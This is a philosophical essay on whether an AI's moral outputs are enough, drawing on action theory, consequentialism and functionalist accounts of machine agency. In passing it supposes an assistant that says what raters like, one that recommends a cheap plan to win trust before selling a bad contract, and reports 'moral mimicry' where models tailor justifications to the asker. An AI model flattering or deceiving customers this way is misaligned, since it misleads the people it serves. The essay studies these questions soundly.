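# Is It Enough That an AI Behaves Morally? Judging Outputs, Reasons and Agency

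## What it means to judge an AI by its outputs

Output-only assessment means judging an AI system solely by what it says and does, not how or why it does so. Engineers use this method when they give a system a set of test questions and count the acceptable answers. It becomes controversial when the questions are moral. Some philosophers and engineers hold that an AI that reliably gives good moral answers is good enough, whatever produces them. Others reply that morality also concerns why an agent acts and whether its conduct comes from its own intentions. The argument is older than chatbots, but it now applies to large language models, the text-producing systems behind them. People already like the moral advice these models give. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's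 ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column.

Suppose a phone company runs two customer assistants, System A and System B. A customer asks about her plan. A cheaper one would suit her better, but the company would rather not mention it. Both systems tell her about it in the same words, so she saves the same money either way. System A tells her because silence would mislead her, while System B tells her because people rated answers like that highly during its training. What, if anything, is wrong with System B?

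Many people will say that nothing is wrong with System B. Others will feel that it acted rightly by luck, like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because it is good for trade. These reactions may not conflict, because "wrong with System B" could mean several things.

### Three questions

Was the output right? Is the agent good? Should we use the system?

The output was right because the plan exists, it suits the customer, and leaving it out would have misled her. These are facts about tariffs and customers, so both systems get the same mark for the output. If the systems differ, they differ as agents, assuming either is an agent at all. Whether to use one of them depends on how often it gets such cases right, how serious a mistake would be, what the company would do instead, and who answers for the errors, none of which can be learned from a single exchange.

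Whether an output is right, whether the agent that produced it is morally good, and whether the system is worth using are separate questions. System A might have the best of reasons for recommending a plan that the company withdrew yesterday. Its output would be wrong, but that would not make it a worse agent. A smoke alarm is worth owning even though it isn't morally good, and an assistant with perfect integrity would be unsuitable for customer service if it took a day to reply.

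People in this debate often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) reviewed the literature on whether machines can be moral agents and found the key concepts so confused that it was unclear how far opponents were "even addressing the same question". They propose that people stop asking what moral agency consists in and ask how far to include machines in practices such as holding someone responsible. In effect, they take up the question of use and set aside the question of the good agent.

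Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, takes a similar approach to language models. He assumes that they have no moral agency, genuine understanding or consciousness. He proposes ten criteria for judging, before a model is deployed, whether its observable behaviour reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do. They include sensitivity to context and corrigibility (readiness to take correction). Pointing out that System B has no good motives does not refute Brophy, because he assumes this from the start, but he also gives no reason to think that System B is good.

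The questions can still bear on each other. May and his co-authors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. Both assistants show moral performance, but only System A shows moral competence. According to the UAB Reporter, the co-authors think competence is probably the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. This is an empirical claim and could be false, but if it is true, anyone deciding whether to use System B has a practical interest in its reasons, even if they don't care about its character.

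The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for its use on particular occasions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this history and adds that whether "moral competence" fits a language model at all is already contested. Most existing tests do not examine competence. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticizes evaluations for looking mainly at whether a model's verdicts match human ones.

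### Outputs, actions and reasons

An output is whatever a system emits on some occasion, such as a line of text or an instruction to another program. Behaviour is what the system does across many situations. Neither term implies intention. A branch falling or a thermostat clicking is mere behaviour, something a thing does without acting intentionally.

An action is more than an output. Wittgenstein asked what remains of my raising my arm once you take away the fact that the arm goes up. A sleeper's arm may also go up if someone tickles him, but he has not raised it. The most widely held answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* credits in its modern form to Donald Davidson, is that an event counts as an intentional action because it is causally connected to certain mental states. In Davidson's original version, these were a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.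 Misselhorn's *Artificial Moral Agents* applies this account to machines, treating a moral reason as a moral "pro-attitude" (roughly, an attitude that something ought to come about) combined with a matching belief. To have such a reason, System A would need something like an aversion to misleading people and a belief that silence would mislead this person.

The word "reason" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. A motive, in ordinary speech, is the desire or concern behind a motivating reason. The fact that silence would mislead the customer gives both systems a normative reason to speak up. Both act in accordance with that reason, but it is a motivating reason only for System A.

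System B may still contain an accurate representation of the fact that silence would mislead the customer. But an agent can have a reason to do something without doing it for that reason. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and a cream soda, and knows that he can get both at Gus the Barber's. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he goes for the haircut. Davidson argued that a reason the agent has explains the action only if it is among the action's causes. So if System B's representation played no part in producing the reply, System B did not speak up for that reason.

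Causation is not quite enough, though. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Something similar could happen in a phone assistant. Suppose a filter would have cut the cheaper plan from the reply, but an internal state that registers the danger of misleading the customer happens to jam it. Philosophers have proposed further conditions to rule out such cases, such as that the mental state must keep guiding the behaviour and that the behaviour must adjust when circumstances change.

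Some philosophers reject the causal account and explain actions by their goals, but they still need a way to identify the reason an agent acted on. One proposal is to ask what the agent would have done if a given reason had been absent. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefit, she ate it for her health. The same test applies to the two assistants. If the customer's situation had been the same but raters had preferred discreet silence, System B, as described, would have kept quiet.

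### What three theories make of the two systems

Defenders of output-only assessment tend to appeal to consequentialism, behaviourism or functionalism, sometimes without saying which. Consequentialism is a theory about what makes conduct right, while behaviourism and functionalism are theories about what it is to have a mental state or capacity. One could accept any of the three and reject the other two.

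Consequentialists judge acts, rules or traits by the value of their results. In the classic version, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce a better balance of good over bad, so on this view the two replies to the customer are equally right. *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* states that motives do not enter the theory at its most basic level.

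Consequentialists can still take motives and character into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes philosophers who judge a motive or a character trait by the results of having it. System B's tendency to say what raters liked did good this time, but it might do harm wherever raters like flattery, and a consequentialist has good reason to count that against it. Under another variant, motive consequentialism, an act's moral quality depends on the consequences of its motive, so System B's reply could be wrong even though it harmed nobody. Other consequentialists make rightness depend on the results that the agent foresaw or intended. In the encyclopedia's example, Carol notices that her hamburger meat is rotten but does not want to buy more, so she feeds it to her children, hoping it will not make them sick, and it does. She acted wrongly if foreseen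 consequences matter, but not if only intended ones do. Applying either rule requires knowing what Carol foresaw or intended.

So a consequentialist may be content with outputs, but the definition doesn't require this. Behaviourism gives a stronger reason to judge by outputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, analytical behaviourists hold that the idea of a mental state is the idea of a disposition to behave in certain ways. On this view, to say that Henry has a toothache is to say that he is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. If the same is true of morality, moral capacity is just a disposition to behave morally, and there is no further fact about System B that we would miss by judging its outputs.

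Behaviourism is easy to confuse with the much milder view that we should require behavioural evidence before crediting anyone with a state of mind. Nearly everyone holds that view to some degree. An engineer who says "we can only test what it does" is making a claim about evidence, which does not commit her to behaviourism.

Even a behaviourist needs more than a good test score to judge an AI moral. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by the philosopher Ned Block, sets out the most careful behaviourist definition of intelligence he could devise, in order to attack it. It defines intelligence as the disposition to respond sensibly to a sequence of verbal stimuli, "whatever they may be", which includes every question a judge might have asked but did not. Passing a test is only a sign of this disposition, since the pass may have been an accident. The same is true of a Moral Turing Test, in which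 a judge tries to tell a machine's moral answers from a person's. By definition, the whole range of possible outputs would be enough, but nobody has ever observed that range. If System B would fall silent in front of some other customer and System A would not, a behaviourist can tell them apart. The behaviourist must say that they are morally the same only if their outputs would never differ in any situation.

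Behaviourism faces well-known objections. A skilled actor can show all the signs of pain without feeling any. What a person is disposed to do also depends on other states of mind, so someone who believes it will rain may still leave his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. Block thought these objections did not quite apply to intelligence, because it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. He argued instead that two systems could match in every actual and possible response and still differ in intelligence because of how they process information. As an example, he described a machine that answers as an intelligent person would but has no intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but contends that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processing.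 Block also did not require an intelligent system to have human psychological mechanisms. He wrote that it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do by means of quite different mechanisms.

Functionalists agree with behaviourists that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, but they reject the claim that behaviour is all there is to a mind. They define a mental state as whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other mental states and behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, a desire to be out of it, and wincing or moaning if no stronger desire intervenes. Silicon could play that role as well as nerve cells could. But the role includes relations among inner states, so two systems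 can give the same answer while in different states. A functionalist who wants to know whether System B cares about misleading people has to ask what in System B plays the role that this concern plays in an honest person. To find out, she may, and perhaps must, examine the system's internal workings.

"Functionalism" is used more loosely in machine ethics. Behdadi and Munthe explain that a "functionalist" about moral agency there requires only certain behaviours and reactions, which opponents treat as mere indicators of agency. Brophy likewise calls his position moral functionalism and bases it on observable behaviour. In the stricter vocabulary, this view is closer to behaviourism, and Brophy's version is a rule about deployment and hardly a theory of mind.

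### How a language model comes to give moral answers

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the next fragment of a word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the fragment that actually follows more probable. The text includes advice columns, court judgments, novels and philosophy papers, so a model that predicts it well has to learn a good deal about what people say when someone lies or breaks a promise. No one programs in a moral theory. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that until recently most people thought an AI would need such a theory, or some method of learning values from human choices. Training on text, followed by some further tuning, turned out to be enough for "at least a certain kind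 and degree of moral reasoning".

Further tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with suitable replies. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which is better, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the assistant towards answers that this second model scores highly. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces much of the human rating with written principles. The model criticises and redrafts its own answers using these principles, and an AI judge then compares answers by the same standard. In their basic forms, both methods reward the text of the answer, so the training is itself a form of output-only assessment, repeated many times.

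It is natural to call the result imitation, since the first stage rewards resemblance to human writing and the second rewards answers that please a judge. The UAB Reporter article describes the models as having "essentially memorized the entire internet" and as talented at guessing the answer we want to hear. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, May's co-authors on the competence proposal, describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model may reproduce the look of moral reasoning without doing any. Some experiments fit this description. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of whoever was asking. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rated the moral explanations of 13 models on a scale of moral development. Most human adults reason at stage 4, but the models clustered at stages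 5 and 6, and some gave these higher-stage justifications for choices typical of a much lower stage.

Other findings fit it less well. The same survey of earlier work in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that researchers can identify moral categories in a model's internal activity with a simple linear formula, most clearly in its middle layers, even though nobody explicitly trained the model on those categories. This suggests some abstraction beyond copied phrases. Zhu and Lazar re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark on which leading models had looked mediocre. Philosophers had written a checklist of the considerations that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and the models' free-form answers were scored against it. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the checklists themselves. On 100 cases, three leading models included 84 to 89 per cent of what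 the philosophers had listed, whereas their free-form answers had scored 68 to 72 per cent.

This is good evidence that the models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence about anything else. Four small models, which did far worse in free-form answers (54 to 58 per cent), scored 81 to 86 per cent on the checklist task, so the task hardly separates strong systems from weak ones. A model could also know that silence would mislead a customer and still be System B, for the same reason that Larry can know about the cream soda.

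Calling a capacity "imitation" also confuses where it came from with what it is now. The description of System B has the same flaw. System B speaks up "because people rated such answers highly", but that could be true of System A too. Ratings may have given System A its aversion to misleading people, much as praise makes some children honest. The two could even have gone through the same training. System B is the worse agent only if its reply still depends on what a rater would like, and not on whether the customer ends up deceived, and nobody can tell that from the training method alone.

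## The consequentialist case for judging results alone

Even if System B's reply depended on what raters like, a consequentialist can argue that it hurt no one, because the customer got the cheaper plan. A well-meaning clerk who forgot to mention that plan would have left her paying more.

The argument behind this reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters morally is how people fare.
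2. A system's motive affects no one except through what the system does.
3. Therefore, if a system makes better decisions than the available alternative, we should use it, whatever its motives.

"Better" means better for the people affected than leaving the decision to whoever would otherwise make it, usually people who also make mistakes. The conclusion is only about whether to use System B, so a defender doesn't need to show that it is a good agent. Anyone who would reject the system because of its motives has to explain why customers should put up with more mistakes for that reason.

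### Mill's rescuer

Mill's *Utilitarianism* is the classic source for separating the act from the motive. In chapter 2, Mill writes that someone who saves a drowning person does what is morally right, whether from duty or in the hope of being paid. The motive affects what we should think of the rescuer. By this standard, both phone assistants did the right thing.

J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the man out to torture him, and Davies questioned whether that rescue is morally right. Mill replied that the tyrant is performing a different act, since the rescue is only "the necessary first step of an act far more atrocious" than letting the man drown. For Mill, the morality of an action depends entirely on the intention, which is what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes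 him will it, and it affects the morality of the act only if it changes what he does.

This reply supports output-only assessment less than it seems to. A witness who saw only the rescue could not tell which act she was watching. Suppose System B recommends the cheap plan to win the customer's trust, so that it can sell her a bad contract in the spring. If a system can intend anything, then by Mill's standard System B is already doing something different from System A, even though today's transcripts are identical. The company could find this out by waiting until spring, but the customer would be better off if the company found out sooner.

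Mill also gives consequentialists a reason to care about motives. He thinks a motive matters especially when it reveals a habitual disposition, or "bent of character," that is likely to lead to useful or hurtful actions. Such a motive is evidence about what the agent will do next.

### Machines that calculate consequences

Some defenders of consequentialism in machine ethics want a machine not only to produce good results but also to work out for itself which act has the best results. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that consequentialism is the most plausible foundation for a machine's ethics because it is easy to compute, and that a machine could add up results more reliably and impartially than a person. Della Foresta cites work by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and a colleague, who showed how a program could apply hedonistic act utilitarianism,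 the version of consequentialism that judges each act by the pleasure and pain it produces.

Della Foresta's main example is a crash on a crowded motorway. A self-driving car with five passengers is about to be hit by another vehicle. Whether it brakes, accelerates or does nothing, more than five people are likely to be hurt. A second self-driving car, with one passenger, is in the next lane, and the two cars can communicate. If the second car drives itself off the road, the first can take its place, and perhaps only one person is hurt. Two impartial cars would do this. But if the second car's maker had programmed it always to protect its own passenger, because such cars sell better, the first car would have no good option.

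The main alternative Della Foresta considers is a Kantian machine, which tests whether it could will everyone to follow its rules of conduct. It cannot choose between two of its rules when they conflict, which is dangerous if nobody is supervising it. Della Foresta argues that a consequentialist machine would not have to know nearly everything, because it could use rules of thumb, as people do, and give most weight to nearby effects.

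The claim that consequentialism always gives an unambiguous answer is too strong. Two options can come out equal, and the answer is only as good as the estimates behind it. The car that leaves the road, for example, needs a correct estimate of who else it might hit. The example also counts against judging cars by their outputs alone. The impartial car and the one that protects its passenger might drive identically for years and differ only in a rare crash, so a buyer would need to know what rule her car followed to tell which one she had.

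The argument doesn't help System B much either. Della Foresta is confident in machines whose designers have written the moral theory into them, but thinks machines that learn morality from examples, though promising, are not yet consistent enough to trust. System B, like any language model, learned from examples, so its defenders have to rely on its record.

### Where motive enters the sum

A good record can give consequentialists a strong argument for using an AI system. In a hypothetical housing office, caseworkers decide 10,000 requests for urgent repairs a year and get 8% of them wrong, or 800. An AI system gets 5% wrong, or 500. Using the system would prevent 300 errors a year, some of which would leave families without heating in winter. If the office rejected the system because the system lacked a sincere concern for tenants, those families would go without heating.

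Now add a chance, p, that conditions change. Perhaps a new law brings in requests unlike any that the system has handled, and its error rate jumps to 40%, while the caseworkers still get 8% wrong. The number of errors to expect from the system is then

500 × (1 − p) + 4,000 × p = 500 + 3,500p.

This equals the caseworkers' 800 when p = 300/3,500, or about 8.6%. If such a change is more likely than that, the office should keep its caseworkers.

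The system's motive can affect p. Suppose the office can choose between two systems, each with a 5% error rate so far. One approves repairs because the tenants need them, and the other because the requests resemble ones that its trainers approved. If investigators put p at 2% for the first system and 12% for the second, the office should expect 570 errors from the first and 920 from the second. It should prefer the first system to its caseworkers, but prefer its caseworkers to the second, even though the two systems have the same record. Models sometimes fail when conditions change, though how well their reasons predict this is a further question.

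Motive matters in this calculation only through its effect on p, and outdated software could raise p just as much. The office can also protect itself without learning anything about motives. Suppose staff check samples of the decisions, notice after the first 1,000 that errors have jumped, and hand the rest back to the caseworkers. The bad case then produces 400 + 720 = 1,120 errors instead of 4,000, and the office can tolerate a p of up to about 48%. But if nobody checks and each error under the new conditions does twice the harm, the limit falls to 4%.

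So consequentialism does not entail output-only assessment. If looking into a system's reasons would cheaply improve the estimate of p, a consequentialist who refuses to look is making a mistake by her own standards. If it would cost more than it could save, she should leave the reasons alone. (A full calculation would also include anything people lose by no longer making such decisions themselves.)

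### What makes a motive good

The housing calculation assumes the second premise, that the motive matters only through the system's decisions. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, argues that this is false of people. Motive utilitarianism is the view that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. Adams shows that the motives with the most utility do not always lead to the most useful acts.

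His example is Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres. Jack wants to see everything, so he stays all day and studies even a choir screen he doesn't enjoy much. He will miss dinner and have to drive for hours in the dark, which he hates. He would have been happier overall if he had left earlier, so act utilitarianism implies that he is wrong to stay. But if he had cared more about maximizing utility than about seeing the cathedral, he would have enjoyed the whole visit much less. His enthusiasm does more good than the wasted hours do harm, and that good comes from his eagerness to see everything rather than from his decision to look at the choir screen.

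Adams also compares two women. Martha is a scrupulous utilitarian who has always done the most useful thing she could. This included trying to develop warmer, less calculating interests, but she failed. Mary has always had such interests, and everyone around her is happier for it. A motive utilitarian has reason to say that Mary has lived better, although nobody could fault Martha's actions. By the same reasoning, if two AI systems both had perfect outputs, one could still have better motives.

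But it is hard to see how this would happen with the phone assistants. Jack's enthusiasm did good because he enjoyed himself. If System A enjoys nothing, its aversion to misleading people can't do good in that way. A customer might be comforted to think that the assistant cares about her, but the comfort comes from her belief and would be the same if the belief were false. Adams's objection to the second premise therefore has less force when applied to machines, and the case for ignoring motives is stronger for a phone assistant than for a person, at least if the assistant has no experiences.

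Adams raises another difficulty that does affect System B. To judge a motive by the usual results of its type, we have to decide which type it belongs to. A desire to protect Henry Franklin might also be described as a desire to protect one's husband, the head of one's government, or a man who has betrayed the public trust, and these types of desire have very different results on average. System B's motive could be described as a wish for approval, which often leads to flattery, or as a wish for the approval of careful raters who reward honesty, which may seldom do so. The raters' preferences for this one answer aren't enough to settle which description to use. Adams was not inclined to believe any purely utilitarian theory of the worth of motives. He points out that an industrialist's greed may sometimes do more good than kindness would, and we still want to call it the worse motive.

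Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, uses results as the criterion of rightness, or what makes an act right, but does not require people to think about results all the time. They can use a different decision procedure, or way of deciding what to do. *The Alienation Objection* describes Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" as someone committed to living a life that is in fact good by consequentialist standards, without being especially concerned with thinking like a consequentialist. For example, a pharmacist who checks every label twice, even when she feels sure, may prevent more harm than one who calculates each time whether a second check is worthwhile.

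So neither phone assistant has to calculate consequences to satisfy a consequentialist. System A can think about honesty and System B about raters, and both replies are right if they do the most good. Railton's distinction also exposes a gap in Della Foresta's argument. Even if results make acts right, it doesn't follow that a machine should decide by adding them up. A machine that told the truth and kept its promises might do more good, especially if its estimates of the results were poor.

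Cocking and Oakley (1995) reply that Railton's proposal does not make consequentialism compatible with friendship. A consequentialist friend may never think about the general good over dinner, but he is still disposed to end the friendship if it stops serving that good. Cocking and Oakley object to this disposition, whatever his motives at the moment. System B's honesty is also conditional, because it lasts only as long as raters like it. A consequentialist choosing a phone assistant cares about this condition only to the extent that it might fail, so it belongs in p. Someone who wanted from an adviser what people want from a friend could object to the condition even if it never failed.

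Driver, in *Uneasy Virtue*, gives a consequentialist reason to doubt that System B lacks a virtue that System A has. She defines a virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good consequences, and does not require the person who has it to understand what is good about it. Most of us count modesty as a virtue, for instance, even though modest people may underrate their own achievements. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* explains that on her view a virtue doesn't require good motives or intentions either.

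If machines can have character traits, System B could be virtuous by this definition. Its habit of telling customers about cheaper plans would be a virtue if it systematically did good, whatever the reason for the habit. Driver's definition concerns the good that a trait does in the actual world, so if raters keep liking honesty, the fact that they might have liked silence doesn't count against System B. The housing office can't dismiss such possibilities, because it has to choose before it knows which conditions will become actual. Relying on a trait could be unwise when the office makes its choice, even if the trait turns out to be a virtue.

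Not all consequentialists would go as far as Driver. *What Even Consequentialists Should Say About the Virtues* (2007) agrees that virtue has few psychological requirements, but argues that a trait can also be a virtue because it is valuable in itself. This would affect the first premise of the argument for using System B. If a sincere concern for others is good in itself, a world that contains it is better in one respect, and a consequentialist can count that among the results, though she would still have to weigh it against the number of families left without heating.

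### How people judge machines

Many people already seem to judge machines by results. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) presented dozens of situations to 5,904 people in the United States. They randomly assigned each person to read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing, and roughly 150 to 200 people judged each version.

In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000. A politician or an algorithm can save half the town for certain, or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the gamble failed, participants judged the politician's decision more morally correct than the algorithm's, although they rated both as equally intentional. They still preferred the politician when the gamble succeeded, but judged the two about equally when the choice was to save half.

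Hidalgo and his co-authors then used more than 27,000 responses to predict how wrong an act seemed from how harmful and how intentional it seemed, with all three rated from 0 to 1. For a completely unintentional act, going from no harm to extreme harm added about 0.35 to the wrongness rating if a machine did it, but only about 0.2 if a person did. For an extremely harmful act, going from completely unintentional to extremely intentional added 0.35 to 0.40 for a person and 0.14 to 0.20 for a machine. The book's summary is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, which Hidalgo and his co-authors acknowledge is a simplification, since intention made some difference for machines too. The estimates are also rough, because whether a human or a machine acted changed the ratings of harm and intention themselves. The researchers used those ratings as predictors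 anyway, which they call a "heroic assumption".

In a follow-up from the same research group, *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) collected 625 usable responses in the United Kingdom to nine scenarios, most of them from the book. They found the same pattern, with mostly similar results but smaller effects. This time they also varied the description of the machine. When they described it as able to plan and act, participants gave more weight to its intentions and judged it more as they would a human. Describing it as able to feel made no consistent difference.

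Other studies have produced more mixed results. Merz and Terrucha, in *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, had participants punish human and AI deciders in a game that separates intentions from outcomes. In their preliminary results, punishment depended mostly on outcomes, and intentions had only a marginal effect, even when the decider was human. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. 71.1% thought it permissible for a repairman to divert the train, and the same share thought so of a repair robot. When the description mentioned that company engineers had programmed the robot, the figure fell to 61.8%. The experiment shows that a machine's origins can affect how people judge it even when the act and its results stay the same,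 though it did not test intentions against outcomes.

People don't always want machines to maximize the number of lives saved. In the early experiments of *Innocence over utilitarianism*, participants judged a robot more favorably when it rescued one innocent accident victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident.

Even the clearest of these findings would not show that consequentialists are right. The housing office should not reason as the tsunami participants did. The gamble and the safe choice would each save half the town on average, so the algorithm that gambled and failed chose no worse than the one that gambled and succeeded. Their results differed only by luck, so judging them by those results would reward or penalize luck. A consequentialist deciding which system to use needs to know how each system's decisions turn out over many cases, including cases that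 haven't happened yet.

People may also give little weight to a machine's intentions simply because they doubt that it has any. That would explain the findings without supporting consequentialism, since even someone who thinks intentions matter enormously would judge a machine by its results if they doubted it had intentions. The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation, since intentions counted for more once participants read that the machine could plan and act.

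Hidalgo and colleagues say their book is about how people judge machines, not how they should, but these attitudes can still have consequences. The book gives the example of a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes than doctors but that people reject because they react more strongly to its mistakes. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool would have to account for the patients who would refuse it, even if the hospital thought they were wrong.

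## The functionalist case for moral agency without an inner life

A consequentialist can recommend System B without deciding whether it is a moral agent. Some functionalists address that question too, arguing that a machine could be a moral agent even if it felt nothing, because moral agency depends on what a system can do. They disagree about which abilities it needs and whether its conduct must come from anything like a mind.

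### Floridi and Sanders on mindless morality

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend the least demanding account, "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility. They think people disagree about what an agent is partly because they describe things in different ways without saying so.

Floridi and Sanders therefore first fix a level of abstraction, the set of observables someone uses to describe a thing. An observable is a variable with a definite range of values, together with a statement of the feature it stands for. They give the example of three people discussing what is probably a car. Anne, who might buy it, mentions the anti-theft device and the single previous owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, mentions the engine and the worn leather. Carole, an economist, mentions fuel consumption and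 market value. All three may be right, since each uses a different set of observables. Some levels still suit a purpose better than others, and Anne's would be of little use to a mechanic.

At the chosen level, Floridi and Sanders describe a thing by its states and by the rules that take it from one state to the next. It counts as an agent at that level if it has three properties:

- Interactivity: it and its environment can act on each other.
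- Autonomy: it can change its own state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

The choice of level can decide whether something is an agent. Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built in the early 1960s out of matchboxes and beads, learns to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of some 300 positions, with coloured beads for the possible moves, and the operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss he removes the beads for the losing moves, and after a draw or a win he adds more beads for the moves Menace played, so it gradually stops losing. A single game shows no learning, but someone who watches a long tournament sees Menace adapt, so at that level it is an agent. But someone who can also see inside the boxes finds that only the number of beads changes while the rule stays the same, and at that level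 Menace is not an agent.

On this account, an agent is a moral agent if it can perform an action that can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders imagine two carers in a hospital, H and W. Both take in information about a patient, choose between courses of action and revise their procedures based on past treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is software, but nothing observable at this level of description shows which is which. So anyone who calls the human a moral agent should say the same of the software, unless the description leaves out something essential.

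Critics have suggested that Floridi and Sanders's account might leave out goals, intentions and freedom. Floridi and Sanders reply that they could easily add goals, since software can pursue them. They leave out intentions because including them would presuppose privileged access to the agent's mind. They point out that a consequentialist would still regard people as sources of good and harm even under a description that left out their feelings and intentions. As for freedom, they think it is enough that the agent could have acted differently if it had chosen differently.

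Floridi and Sanders take the objection from responsibility most seriously. The objection is that it would be ridiculous to scold a phone app, so if only responsible beings are moral agents, the app isn't one. They respond by separating responsibility from accountability. An agent is accountable for the good or evil of its actions if it is their source. To be responsible too, and so deserve praise or blame, it must have the right intentional states. A search-and-rescue dog that thinks of the search as a game may be accountable for saving a life without being responsible for it. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother after trying hard to avoid both, so he was accountable for the evil but not responsible for it. Software can be accountable in the same way. Nobody needs to punish it, but engineers can repair, disconnect or delete it.

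Floridi and Sanders also propose judging such an agent with a threshold function, which takes the values of the observables and returns a number. The agent is morally good if the number never exceeds an agreed tolerance, and evil if an action pushes the number above it. For an email filter, the number could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly.

Suppose a filter handles 5,000 messages and gets 40 wrong, letting through 30 pieces of spam and blocking 10 genuine messages. Its error rate is 0.8%, so with a tolerance of 1% it counts as a good agent. If its users think blocking a genuine message is ten times as bad as letting spam through, the weighted errors come to 30 + 100 = 130, or 2.6%, and the filter counts as evil without any change in its behaviour. The users made the moral judgment when they chose the weights and the tolerance, and the filter's score only measures how its outputs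 compare with that judgment. Floridi and Sanders accept that people must use ethical judgment to set the tolerance.

### Do the criteria admit too much?

An ordinary thermostat fails the test. It interacts with the room, but it changes state only when the temperature does, and its rule stays the same. According to Floridi and Sanders, a hospital thermostat that also monitors patients' well-being fails too. But if it could regulate its own criteria for operation, they say, it would become an agent, and it would be a moral agent because patients can suffer from the cold.

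A spam filter that learns its user's preferences already counts as a moral agent under this test, provided that the user can't see its code. It sorts mail, runs without prompting and changes its rules in response to corrections. It can also do harm, for instance by hiding an email about a hospital appointment.

The result is less clear for a present-day AI agent, such as a language model with tools to read email, search the web and buy things. It interacts with its surroundings and, once given a task, can carry out many steps without further instructions. But its developers usually don't change the model's internal numbers after releasing it. The agent may keep notes on past tasks and consult them later, which looks like learning to the user. An engineer who can read the notes sees a fixed model responding to a longer input, much as someone who can see Menace's beads sees a fixed rule. If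 the agent keeps no notes, it doesn't adapt from one task to the next, so over a series of tasks it would fail a test that the spam filter passes, even though, unlike the filter, it can explain what is wrong with breaking a promise.

So the criteria admit too much, and they also rank systems in an order that has little to do with morality. And because the filter adapts only at a level of abstraction that hides its code, it would stop counting as a moral agent for users who read the code if the company published it.

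Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects to the autonomy criterion. She writes that tornadoes also operate without human help, and that this has no bearing on whether they are agents. This is a fair objection to autonomy taken alone, but Floridi and Sanders require all three properties, and a tornado does not learn from experience. The spam filter is a harder case for them because it has all three. They accept that it counts as a moral agent, and describe the larger class of moral agents as the main "cost" of their approach.

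Functionalists hope to deal with harmful software without first finding a person to blame. Many teams may have worked on a program, using components from elsewhere, and others may have maintained it for years. But investigators can already trace a crash to faulty brakes without calling the brakes moral agents. With software that adapts, however, nobody may have designed the fault. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the question of whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it.

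Véliz worries about this use of the idea. If people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who designed and commissioned them may escape blame, which would encourage recklessness. Floridi and Sanders could answer that the software is only accountable and that people can still be responsible. Véliz rejects the distinction, because for her an accountable being is answerable to others and open to blame or punishment. Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "accountable". Véliz could grant that a filter is the source of some harm, which is all that Floridi and Sanders mean by the word, and still deny that it is a moral agent.

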